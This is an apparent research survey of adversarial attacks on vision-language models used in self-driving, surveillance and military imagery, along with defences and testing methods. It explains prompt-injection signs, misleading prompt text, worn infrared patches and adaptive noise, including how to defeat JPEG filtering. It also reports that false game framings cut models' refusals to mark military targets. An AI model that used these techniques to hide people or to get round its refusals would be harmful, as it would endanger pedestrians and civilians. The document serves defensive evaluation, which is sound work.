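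*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces text instead of removing it. It finds the words most likely to affect the answer, swaps them for two different irrelevant texts in turn, and checks whether the model's answers agree. For example, if a sign says no one is on the crossing, the model has to answer again without seeing that claim. The method needs no access to the model's internals. In tests on four VLMs, it had a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%.

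The defence still fails to recover roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and the additional answers take time that a moving car may not have. The harm rate might not stay low on a road. If the software replaces the words on a genuine stop sign with two irrelevant phrases, the model could give the same wrong answer both times, and the agreement would make that answer look reliable. Testing this defence requires scenes in which the right action depends on a real sign.

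### Training and changing the encoder

Researchers have also tried to make encoders less sensitive to written words. *Dyslexify* lists earlier methods that retrain the encoder, add a learned transformation to its output or put a learned token before the text. Its own method needs no retraining. While the model runs, it suppresses the components that respond to written words. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* takes a similar approach and reports that several recent VLMs answer substantially better under typographic attack.

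These methods require access to the encoder and could make the model worse at reading genuine signs. Good results on recognising objects don't rule that out, because a model can identify a mislabelled apple while ignoring the label, but the words on a road sign can change what the car should do.

Burbano and colleagues propose safety training that teaches models to refuse visual commands, such as instructions on signs. They don't test it, and they warn that discouraging models from reading text would remove useful abilities. Chung and colleagues mention asking for more detailed reasoning as another defence, but this may not help because the CHAI attack also misleads the reasoning that comes before the decision.

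### Separating what a sign says from what the car does

A system could accept instructions only from known senders. This authentication works for a household robot with a fixed group of users, but Burbano and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everyone who may need to direct traffic on a public street. A road worker with a temporary sign, for example, may have no way to prove their authority to a car.

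Chang and colleagues separate perception from decision-making. In their system, several model-based agents assess whether a visual cue is reliable before it can influence the plan. The system preserved more than 95% of helpful cues and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, whereas six existing defences lost many of the helpful cues. A misleading cue counted as successful if the plan moved closer to the sign's instruction than to the user's.

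This is the most promising result for systems that have to obey some signs and ignore others, but the averages may not carry over to driving. The primary tests included 250 image-editing cases and 100 household robot tasks. Even a car that followed 95% of helpful cues would miss one in 20, and the harm would depend on which one. The separation also works only if the part that reads the scene passes on the sign's words as an observation and the planner doesn't treat them as an order.

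A fair test of any of these defences shows the same street with no sign, a harmless sign, a misleading sign and a genuine sign that the car should follow. The misleading signs should be in several languages, because CHAI also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, and an English-only filter could miss these attacks. A defence that reduces unsafe decisions with the misleading sign but increases them just as much with the genuine one has replaced one danger with another.

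### What this means for cars on sale

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* combines two separate experiments in its headline and introduction. The pedestrian example used a sign added digitally to a photograph from a driving dataset. The experiment with printed signs used a small robot in a corridor with no people. Neither experiment involved a commercially available car.

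In February 2026, the automotive supplier Mobileye told Ismail (2026), for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, that such an attack would matter only if a car relied on one model for everything from sensing to control. Mobileye says its own system combines several models with separate safety checks. An unnamed source at a self-driving company also told Ismail that no production car was then controlled by a VLM alone. Both statements are consistent with the experiments, in which CHAI changed the decision of a single model with no independent system to reject it. However, neither statement is a test result, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in reassuring buyers.

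How much another system helps depends on the command. If the VLM recommends a turn toward a person, radar or lidar can still detect the person. If the sign directs the car the wrong way down an empty one-way street, there may be no obstacle to detect, and the car would need a map or a traffic rule to reject the turn.

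## Testing with misleading text supplied alongside the image

A misleading sign works only if the camera captures it and the model can read it. Text that goes straight into the prompt doesn't have these limits. Suppose a car's camera shows a pedestrian on a crossing, but the prompt also contains a note that the crossing is closed and empty. If the model then reports a clear road, a filter that looks for altered images won't detect the attack. Rewording the question can weaken the effect of faint noise in an image, but it leaves the false note in place.

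### Where the text comes from

*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) lists several places where free text enters the networks that connect cars to each other and to roadside equipment. Language models in these networks summarise messages and support human operators, but don't directly brake or steer the cars.

A driving model may also receive voice commands or pick up passengers' speech. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) simulates both, among other disturbances. In image analysis, the text might be a caption or an incident report.

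| Text in the prompt | Who could make it false |
|---|---|
| Hazard message or roadside advisory | An insider with valid credentials |
| Navigation update or phone app | The provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems |
| Voice command or cabin conversation | The driver or a passenger |
| Caption, incident report or metadata | Anyone who can edit the record |
| Summary by an earlier model | Anyone who attacked that model's input, or nobody, if the model made a mistake |
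| The question itself | The operator, perhaps by accident ("Confirm that the yard is empty") |

A digital signature proves who sent a message but not that its content is true. Dewangan and Msahli's safeguard begins with a filter for suspicious phrases and disguised characters, but a plain statement such as "no pedestrians at the north crossing" contains neither.

Text can also become inaccurate without an attacker. The driving model in *Less is More* (2025) receives the same written description of a scene with every frame, so the description may no longer fit if a pedestrian steps out halfway through.

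### How words outweigh a clear image

As with words on a sign, the language model has no built-in rule that gives the image priority over the text. How much each one affects the answer depends on training, in which the accompanying text is usually true and the model learns to follow instructions.

Jeong (2023), in *Hijacking Context in Large Multi-modal Models*, gave an early example using FROMAGe, a model that was captioning the last image of a picture story. When Jeong added one unrelated football picture with its caption, the model described a football game. The effect was stronger when the added pair came just before the last image. GPT-4V was not misled in the one example shown, and Jeong reports no success rates.

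Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested how misleading text affects 11 vision-language models. They chose 920 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly, all about everyday photographs. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write messages supporting a wrong answer through repetition, seemingly logical arguments, claims of expertise or emotional language. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to about 52%. Accuracy fell to 16% for GPT-4o-mini and 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

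Which model better resists misleading text can depend on the style of the message. GPT-4o kept 26% of its answers when the message used repetition and 80% when it used logical arguments, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 82% and 43%.

The 48-point drop may overstate the effect of the false content. Every model started at 100%, so a second round of questions could only lower the scores, and the study has no control with a neutral message. The messages also specified which answer to give, so they resemble pressure from an insistent user more than an inaccurate caption. A warning to check the image raised average accuracy by only 4 to 9 points in the four commercial models. These general results don't show how often a model would miss a pedestrian.

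### Distracting text and reasoning models

Liu, Chen and colleagues added distracting hints and pictures to science questions in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026). Training a model to reason step by step gave little protection. An added hint lowered accuracy by 5.75 points for the reasoning model VL-Rethinker and 6.65 for another, MM-EUREKA, compared with 6.95 for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though the reasoning model o4-mini lost only 0.4 points.

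The exact size of the effect on VL-Rethinker is uncertain because the study also reports that only 2.87% of its answers changed from right to wrong, which can't produce a net loss of 5.75 points. In that second analysis, contradictory and misleading hints each lowered accuracy by about 3 points, irrelevant hints lowered it by 1.3, and non sequiturs had no effect, so the content of the hints mattered more than the extra words.

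Liu and colleagues conclude that distracting text generally does more harm than distracting images, but their test on real-world photographs showed the opposite. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67% to 62% with extra text and to 57% with an unrelated image. An encoder hardened against pixel noise didn't help with misleading hints, as one would expect, because they don't pass through it.

### Looking before reading

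A model might resist false text better if it had to describe the image before receiving the text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this on six models in April and May 2026. They call it "contextual sycophancy" when outside text overrides the evidence in the image.

The 998 test cases consist of 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a true sentence, a false sentence and an irrelevant one. For the odd pictures, the false sentence described what people would normally expect. In one picture, for example, someone had put salt in coffee. The false sentence mentioned sugar, and GPT-5.1 answered "sugar".

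In joint reading, the model receives the image and the text together. The staged method uses two calls. In the first, the model describes the image in response to the question, without seeing the text. In the second, it compares its description with the text, under instructions to prefer the description if the two conflict and its confidence in the description is above 0.7. The table gives accuracy on the odd pictures.

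| Model | No text | True text, joint | False text, joint | False text, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 17.8% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 44.1% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 29.3% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 38.3% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 60.1% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 rose from 7.9% to 84.2%, and the other five models all did better with false text than with true text or none. The questions may explain this. Many ask what is usual, such as which utensil people typically use for soup, but the answer marked correct is what the picture shows, in this case a fork. A model that answers "a spoon" may still have recognised the fork. When text is supplied, the prompt also tells the model to prefer the image if the two conflict. False text creates such a conflict,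 which could indicate to the model that the question is about the picture. The same instruction may account for part of the staged method's gain.

The results on ordinary photographs are probably a better guide to street scenes, where pedestrians are common. On those photographs, false text lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64% to 39%.

Hiding the text during the first call accounts for only part of the improvement. When Lai and Huang kept both calls but included the text in the first, GPT-5.1 reached 63.7%. Hiding the text added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by about 5 points.

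Lai and Huang describe five kinds of error but don't report how common each is. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian on a motorway, and the text describes the road as empty. The model might copy the text. It might instead report an empty road because pedestrians don't normally walk on motorways, an error called prior override. It might combine the two and report that someone has just left the road. It might also abstain because the image and text conflict, or report only something too vague, such as "an object". A tester should record abstentions separately, because a car could respond to them by slowing down.

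### When the staged method makes things worse

Compared with joint reading, the staged method lowered Qwen3-Instruct's accuracy from 77.8% to 68.0% with false text and by 11 points with irrelevant text. In one case, the model correctly named a screwdriver under joint reading but reported "no tool visible" under the staged method. If the same happened with a pedestrian, the staged method would have caused the miss it was meant to prevent.

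The results also depend on the source of the false text. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o rewrite the text for 100 of the odd pictures and tested four models. The staged method still raised GPT-5.1's score from 68% to 85%, but joint reading was better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (89% against 85%), Qwen3-Instruct (84% against 68%) and Kimi-K2.5 (88% against 72%).

True context can supply information that the model misses on its first look. Such context raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the odd pictures by almost 21 points, and in case studies from *DriveAction* (2025), it helped GPT-4.1 choose the right driving action. Context matters most when the danger is hidden from the camera. If another car truthfully reports a child behind a parked van, the model may confidently find nobody on its first look, and the staged method would then favour the image over the warning.

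Pedestrians would be safer under a rule that lets text add a person to the scene but never remove one the model found in the image. Lai and Huang didn't test such a rule, and it would let an attacker stop traffic by reporting people who aren't there. The staged method also takes about 1.5 times as long as joint reading, which may be too slow for a moving car.

### How close the driving studies come

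Liao and colleagues corrupted the prompts of driving models in 5,689 frames and measured the planned paths. Under malicious prompts, their own model, RoboDriveVLM, gave no valid path in 2,916 frames, about half the total. The collision rate leaves those frames out, so its fall from 0.14% to 0.10% does not show that the attack made the model safer. Simulated voice commands raised the rate to 0.23%, although the researchers describe most models as robust to them.

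*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing for harm to pedestrians. In 32 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, cars sent each other written descriptions of the road, and an attacker omitted, invented or distorted parts of these descriptions.

| Messages from other cars | Pedestrian collision score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.37 | 72% |
| None | 0.65 | 56% |
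| False | 0.45 | 43% |
| False, with the defence | 0.40 | 63% |

Cars that received false messages covered less of the route, which may partly explain why false messages seem less dangerous than no messages. If the score counts collisions per run, dividing it by the share of the route completed gives 0.51 for honest messages, 1.17 for none, 1.06 for false ones and 0.64 with the defence. Chance may also explain some of the differences, because randomly losing messages led to a higher score (0.88) than having none.

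The defence compares each message with the car's own view, other cars' messages and earlier messages, and looks for signs of harmful intent. It gives each check a suspicion score from 1 to 5 and rejects the message if the weighted average is above 2.5. The car can therefore accept a message despite a clear contradiction. If both comparisons with the car's own view score 4 and every other check scores 1, the average is 2.33 and the car accepts the message.

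These scores count collisions. None of these studies measures how often false text makes a model miss a visible pedestrian, and none reports separate results for soldiers.

### One image, four texts

A tester can measure this directly by showing the model the same image in four separate conversations and asking each time, "Is there a person on the road?" One conversation has no accompanying text. The others each add one sentence, which is true ("A pedestrian is on the crossing"), false ("The crossing is empty") or irrelevant ("Parking is free on Sundays"). The three sentences should be attributed to the same source and be about equally long.

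The table gives invented miss rates for four models on 200 images, each from a different scene with one visible pedestrian.

| Model | No text | True text | False text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 3% | 45% | 10% |
| B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| C | 8% | 7% | 46% | 44% |
| D | 60% | 5% | 62% | 61% |

A and C have almost the same miss rate when given false text, but for different reasons. Irrelevant text raises A's miss rate by 2 points, and false content raises it by another 35. Almost any text makes C miss pedestrians, so shortening the prompt may help more than checking it for false statements. B hardly uses the text. D misses most pedestrians unless true text mentions them, so removing the text would make it more dangerous.

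Comparing results image by image gives stronger evidence than comparing totals. Model A misses 90 pedestrians with false text and 20 with irrelevant text. Suppose it misses 16 under both conditions, 74 only with false text and 4 only with irrelevant text. If false and irrelevant text had the same effect, the 78 images with different results would split about evenly, so a split of 74 to 4 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

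A low miss rate with true text doesn't prove that the model uses the image, because it could be copying the sentence. The tester should repeat all four conditions on matching images of empty streets, where the sentence about a pedestrian is false. If model A reports a person in 40% of those images when given that sentence but in 2% without text, it often accepts the text without support from the image. The benchmark *Drive-P2D* (2026) has separate labels for missing a safety-critical cue and for relying too heavily on text or image, and a tester could use both when reviewing the answers.

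The false text should vary in how detailed it is and come from more than one writer. On Lai and Huang's odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 48% with a short false sentence and 8% with a longer, more specific one. A separate run should replace the neutral question with a leading one, such as "Can you confirm that the road is clear?", to measure how many more people the model misses because of the operator's wording.

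## Testing surveillance, drone and military images

A driving model's mistake can become obvious within seconds, when the car moves, but someone who relies on a written summary of surveillance footage may never see the images. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) circulates AI-generated intelligence products with a notice that no human has touched them, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Readers still can't tell from the notice whether a product has left out a person who was in the images. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven, which automatically finds and labels objects in military imagery and video. This is evidence of automated analysis, but it doesn't show that a VLM writes the summaries.

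### People smaller than one token

The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) covers at least one aerial image collection in which most people measure only 20 to 32 pixels, or even 2 to 20. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) includes a sea rescue example in which a person's bounding box measures about 23×26 pixels in a 1920×1012 frame. Resizing that frame to 336×336 pixels shrinks the box to about 4×9 pixels, less than a fifth of the area of one visual token. Even at full resolution, the box has the area of only 0.8 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6 in Qwen3-VL. Cutting the frame into enlarged tiles would help, so a tester should use the same tiling as the product.

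Detectors often miss such small figures without any attack. *AegisBench* (2026) simulated haze, smoke, rain, muddy water and darkness in aerial search images. In low light, three types of detector found none of the people in either of two datasets. The conditional attack success rate (ASR) can't be calculated for these images because there are no detections for an attack to remove. Reporting an ASR from daylight images alone would hide this failure.

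Good benchmark results may not carry over to a real search either. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad, in which researchers ran a person detector and an anomaly detector on 18,759 frames. Neither produced a useful lead. The person detector missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

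VLMs may have an additional problem with military images. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO warn in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that such images are under-represented in VLM training data. They use VLMs to group a classifier's errors by what the images have in common. The same method could help a tester find out whether most missed people are, say, under trees or beside vehicles.

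### Which attacks become easier or harder

An attacker's options depend on the camera's position, the sensor type and how the footage is stored. The entries below are judgements, not measured rates.

| Route | What helps the attacker | What hinders the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Digital feed | Stored footage allows hours of computation, and a fixed camera keeps the background nearly constant | Compression can remove faint noise added before it |
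| Objects in the scene | A fixed camera has a predictable view | A worn pattern may cover only a few pixels or be out of sight from above, and infrared cameras don't record printed colours |
| Words in the scene | Large lettering can be legible from the air, as in CHAI's drone tests | Small lettering is unreadable from a distance, and ordinary print may disappear in infrared |
| Text supplied with the image | Captions and incident reports often accompany footage, and a reader may not check them against the image | Access controls and edit histories can expose a false entry |

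An attacker who alters the camera's output has to make noise that survives compression, but someone who edits the archive can add noise after the last compression. A tester should try adding noise both before and after compression if the product analyses both live and stored footage.

### Patterns that hid people from detectors

Researchers hid people from conventional detectors with printed patterns before VLMs became common. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven optimised a patch to push the YOLO detector's scores for a person below the reporting threshold. One score measures how likely a box is to contain any object, and another measures how likely that object is to be a person. The printed patch also worked on a person filmed with a camera.

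The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that patches made for YOLO lowered its mean average precision from 65.7% to 0.02%. The patches transferred well to another detector, Faster R-CNN, lowering its score from 75.1% to 1.72%. Mean average precision summarises how accurately a detector finds objects at different thresholds, so these figures aren't miss rates.

Later researchers adapted the idea to clothing and infrared cameras. *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Xu and colleagues made an adversarial T-shirt by modelling how fabric bends. Infrared cameras record emitted heat, so Wei and colleagues hid pedestrians with insulating material instead of printed colours. They later designed a single patch to work against both visible-light and infrared detectors. Adding an infrared camera therefore doesn't guarantee that the software will detect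 the person in at least one of the two views. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends such attacks to VLMs.

The 2025 slow-drive test with a blank and a patterned sheet of paper showed that conventional detectors were still vulnerable. But a patch that lowers a detector's box score may have little effect on a VLM, which has no such score. The best available comparison comes from open-vocabulary models, which match an image with any category described in words. In tests on infrared images of people, three older kinds of pattern made four such models choose a non-person category in 17.67% to 34% of cases. The researchers had re-optimised the patterns for these models, so the results don't show how well the original patterns would have worked.

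### A worn patch in infrared

Those tests come from *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's test of its own patch is the closest published measurement to a model missing a person in infrared. The patch is universal, so the attacker searches for one pattern that works on many images. The pattern has to move images of people away from the part of the vector space where the model usually places them. The search needs no gradients, but the attacker must be able to see the encoder's vectors.

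Hu and colleagues tested 300 images that the model had confidently classified as "person". An attack succeeded if the model then chose any of the 79 other categories. The success rate was 94.33% on OpenAI's CLIP, 61.67% on OpenCLIP, 48% on EVA-CLIP and 34.33% on Meta-CLIP, so it depended heavily on the encoder even though all four models do the same task.

The researchers also filmed a person wearing a cold version of the patch beneath an outer garment. On average, the attack succeeded in 70.76% of cases indoors and 73.96% outdoors. It was weakest at about 11 metres, which is much closer than most drones would be. The physical test apparently used OpenAI's CLIP, the most vulnerable of the four models. The researchers report no control runs with an unoptimised cold patch.

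Unlike a VLM, a classifier that has to choose one category also can't report both a person and a car. The same patch did lower LLaVA-1.5's score for how well its descriptions matched the images, from 66.03 to 48.79, but the study doesn't count how many descriptions omitted the person.

In a digital attack, the patch doesn't have to cover the main object. In *InfraQR*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put a patch resembling a QR code at the edge of each of 300 infrared images, which lowered CLIP's accuracy from 98.67% to 0.7%. They optimised a separate patch for every image, which an attacker could do with stored footage but not with a sticker. *InfraPatch* instead made models report a giraffe that wasn't there in 86% to 100% of cases, using a digital patch that covered about 5% of the image. In the sea rescue frame above, a patch of that size would have about 160 times the area of the person's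 box. These success rates are therefore weak evidence of what a small worn patch could do in a wide aerial view.

### Noise that resembles hot air

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AirflowAttack*, made noise that resembles the distortion caused by warm, turbulent air. They computed a single pattern δ for all images on one surrogate version of CLIP. The loss has the form

α*L*(match) + β(1 − Corr(δ, *A*)),

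where *L*(match) falls as the image matches wrong captions better than the right one, *A* is a set of simulated airflow patterns and Corr measures how closely the noise resembles them. The attack is digital, and the researchers didn't heat any air in front of a camera.

The noise changed the scene category in an average of 48.5% of cases across five CLIP models, ranging from 38.3% on the most resistant model to 54.2% on the surrogate. The noise could change each pixel by up to 100 of 255 levels, far more than in most earlier tests, which used faint noise. In a smaller test with a limit of 20 levels, the success rate was 12.9%.

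At 100 levels, stripes imitating sensor noise also changed 37% of categories on average without being optimised to mislead a model, and ordinary simulated turbulence changed 33.6%. Optimisation added 11.5 percentage points to the effect of the stripes. The loss term that made the noise look like airflow didn't improve the attack, which in a separate test had a success rate of 47.9% with the term and 48% without it.

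Su and colleagues then applied the same noise to six VLMs and asked each to name the scene in 1,000 images.

| Model | Correct scene, clean | Correct scene, ordinary turbulence | Correct scene, AirflowAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.24% | 21.59% | 21.83% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.66% | 16.59% | 14.63% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.46% | 14.39% | 16.22% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.54% | 16.71% | 16.22% |
| GeoChat | 24.27% | 19.76% | 19.39% |
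| H2RSVLM | 24.27% | 18.78% | 20.37% |

The models misidentified most scenes even without noise. Ordinary turbulence lowered average accuracy across the six models to 18.0% and AirflowAttack lowered it to 18.1%, so the optimised pattern had no overall advantage on VLMs. The results are better evidence that these models cope badly with strong interference than that AirflowAttack itself is dangerous.

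The researchers selected the dataset's infrared images by removing files whose names or metadata marked them as colour images, so some of the remaining images may not have come from infrared cameras.

A changed scene category also doesn't mean that the model missed a person. A model may call farmland a building and still report the people there, or name an airport correctly and leave out someone on the runway. Object recognition, which is closer to reporting people, suffered much less. Its score fell by at most 4.6 points, and no change passed the study's strictest statistical test. The results don't list people separately.

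Qwen2.5-VL's explanations could still mislead an analyst. Under attack, the share of infrared features it identified correctly, by the study's measure, rose from 86.59% to 94.43%. Su and colleagues think this happened because the model mistook the added noise for real heat patterns and described temperature differences that weren't in the original image. The ordinary interference had almost the same effect, so a detailed explanation isn't evidence that the image is intact.

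All five of these infrared VLM studies have Chengyin Hu as an author, and several other authors appear on more than one. The studies use different attacks but aren't independent confirmations, so a separate group should repeat at least the test with the worn patch.

### Hidden combatants and mislabelled civilians

No published experiment appears to have measured how often an attack makes a VLM miss a soldier or civilian in military images. The direct military evidence consists of illustrative examples, such as the tank that a model described as an ambulance in the Thales study by Zini and colleagues.

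In late 2026, the US evaluation company Vals AI gave 14 models images from almost 200 simulated drone viewpoints, along with real footage from the war in Ukraine, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. It asked the models to mark military targets or, in some tests, to report whether people were visible. The study didn't test adversarial noise or patches.

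NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79%. These rates mostly measure willingness to do the task, and they count both correct and wrong targets. In one scene, Opus 5.5 marked 14 civilians. In a separate test with satellite images, it marked a school in Minab, Iran, as a military target in 69% of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV carried as *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, that such uses break its rules and that the test doesn't assess the model in real military operations.

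The models complied much more often when given a false context. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the exercise was a video game, it marked a target in 92% of responses, up from 6%. Restyling the same battlefield images to look like game graphics cut Opus 5.5's refusal rate from roughly 90% to about 20% in one test sequence. Both results are evidence that a false context can stop a model from refusing, but they don't show that it changes which people the model detects.

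A missed combatant mainly endangers the soldiers or civilians that person might attack. If the model misses a civilian, that person may die because nobody knows they are there. If it labels a civilian as a combatant, they may be targeted, yet a test that measures only whether the model reports a person would count this as a success.

Reason's *Released Video Footage Shows Disastrous U.S. Drone Strike That Killed Kabul Family* (2022) reports that a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, although footage from two drones showed children nearby. The military had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist. No VLM was involved, but the case shows that accurately reporting people's presence isn't enough to protect them.

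Even a low error rate can affect many civilians, because they usually outnumber combatants. Suppose a set of images shows 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, and a model labels 90% of each group correctly. It correctly labels 18 combatants but also labels 98 civilians as combatants, so 84% of the people it labels as combatants are civilians. If an attack doubles the error rate for civilians to 20%, the model mislabels 196 of them.

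A tester should therefore report three rates: combatants missed, civilians omitted and civilians labelled as combatants. The tester should also accept "person present, role unclear" as an answer, because a figure of a few pixels often has too little detail to show the person's role. Forcing the model to choose could make it miss a combatant or label a civilian as one, and both errors are dangerous.

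### Military research on deception

The best-known public programme in this area is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The US defence research agency DARPA created it to develop defences against broad categories of attack instead of specific, known ones (DARPA, 2019). Its researchers, including teams from IBM, MITRE and Google Research, produced tools that anyone can use. These include Armory, which runs repeatable tests of a defence in different scenarios, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which supplies attacks and defences for those tests (DARPA, 2021).

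DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024. DARPA's Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both added noise and physical attacks. The existence of these tools doesn't show that any fielded system resists deception.

A year later, DARPA (2025) told potential contractors that the security risks of AI on the battlefield were unknown and that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. It was presenting SABER, a new programme in which a team of testers attacks military AI systems with physical, electronic, cyber and adversarial methods. These tests could provide the field evidence that laboratory studies lack. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently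 Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes foundation models and language-driven systems from the planned exercises, so the results won't directly cover VLMs.

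## Hardening the model and filtering its input

If attacks make a model miss people, its developer can filter the input images, check the model's answers or retrain part of the model. The tester then repeats the attacks with the defence in place. The value of this second test depends mainly on whether the attacker takes the defence into account.

### Attacks that plan for the defence

A car's software might compress every image before passing it to the model. In the simplest test of this defence, the tester computes noise using the model alone, compresses the altered images and counts the missed pedestrians. This represents an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. An adaptive attacker includes the compression in the calculation and searches for noise that still works afterwards. If the defence involves random steps, the attacker can average the loss over many random outcomes. This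 method, called expectation over transformation (EoT), is also used to make printed patches work from different views. To get past a detector, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss, so that the noise must both mislead the model and look normal to the detector.

Many recent studies do not test defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) evaluates several defences for CLIP with noise computed on the undefended model. It describes this as realistic because attackers can download the public model without knowing which defence the operator has added. That may be true for a while, but attackers can learn about a product's defence from its documentation, a former employee or repeated experiments. Results against adaptive attacks are therefore a better guide to how long the protection will last.

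An adaptive attack can also fail because the tester ran it badly. Testers can check for this by continuing to raise the perturbation budget. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture with an empty street, so the detection rate must eventually approach zero. If it levels off well above zero, the attack probably isn't working, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

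### Compressing, resizing and adding noise

Filtering the image is the smallest change because it leaves the model as it is. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 20 and faint noise gives a pattern a strength of 6, the strength rounds to 0 and that part of the noise disappears. Shrinking an image removes fine noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. Adding random noise can disrupt the coordinated pixel changes that an attack relies on.

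If compression rounds to multiples of 20, an attacker who knows this can give part of the noise a strength of 11, which rounds up to 20, nearly doubling it. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same, but the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Resizing is easier to plan for because it averages pixels, and averages have ordinary gradients. Against random noise or random cropping, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EoT), which optimizes the attack over many random versions of the image.

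In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) tested two filters on LLaVA-1.5-7B with noise of at most 2/255. The noise reduced the model's accuracy on general questions about photographs to 45%. JPEG compression raised it to 68%, and random changes to the image raised it to 70%. They report no results for attacks adapted to either filter or for the filters on clean images.

JPEG compression did worse in *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with the driving model Dolphins on CADA, the set of attacked driving questions that Wang and colleagues built. Compression lowered the model's average score from 45.0 to 43.2 on clean videos, and by 1.6 to 2.7 points at each of the four attack strengths. The two studies used different noise and may also have used different compression settings. JPEG's rounding can erase much of a change of 2 brightness levels, but CADA's noise starts at about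 5. Even at full strength, that noise lowered the undefended score by no more than about 4 points, so compression had little damage to repair.

Filters could make distant pedestrians especially hard to detect. In a 1920-pixel-wide image from a 90-degree camera, an adult 30 metres away is less than three JPEG blocks wide and seven high. The details that identify such a small figure can be as fine as the noise a filter is meant to remove. Neither study measured how often people were missed, so a tester should compare detection rates at several distances with and without the filter before trying any attack.

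### Asking the question in several ways

Xu and colleagues propose PDA (paraphrase, decomposition, aggregation), a defence that also leaves the VLM unchanged. A separate language model, which doesn't receive the image, writes five paraphrases of the user's question and splits each into three smaller questions. The VLM answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results determines the final answer.

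Suppose an attacked VLM answers "no" when asked whether a pedestrian is on the crossing. The language model is instructed to replace the original noun with descriptive phrases and to write questions whose answers can be checked against each other. One group might be "Is an upright figure visible between the white stripes?", "Are legs or shoes visible on the road?" and "Is the crossing empty?" If the VLM answers "yes" to all three, the last answer contradicts the other two, and the language model might conclude that someone is there. If three of the five groups lead to that conclusion, PDA reports the pedestrian. Xu and colleagues didn't test the method on pedestrians, so this example is invented.

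A majority vote helps only if most of the results are right. If the five results are independent and each has a 60% chance of being right, the vote finds the pedestrian in 68% of cases. If that chance drops to 40%, the vote succeeds in only 32% of cases, which is worse than using a single result. Reporting a pedestrian after any "yes" would raise these figures to 99% and 92%. But if each result has a 5% chance of being a false "yes", this rule would also report someone in 23% of empty scenes.

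In practice the results aren't independent, because the VLM bases every answer on the same altered image. If an attack on the encoder has removed the pedestrian from the visual tokens, rewording the question can't recover that information.

On general image questions, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 44.5% to 75.4% under attack and from 86.2% to 87.1% on clean images. Taking a vote among several sampled answers to the same question reached only 49% under attack, so the rewording seems to matter. PDA helped much less with captions. Their similarity score against reference descriptions rose from 0.753 to 0.774 under attack, compared with 0.858 on clean images. The method may therefore do little for a system that describes scenes without being asked a specific question.

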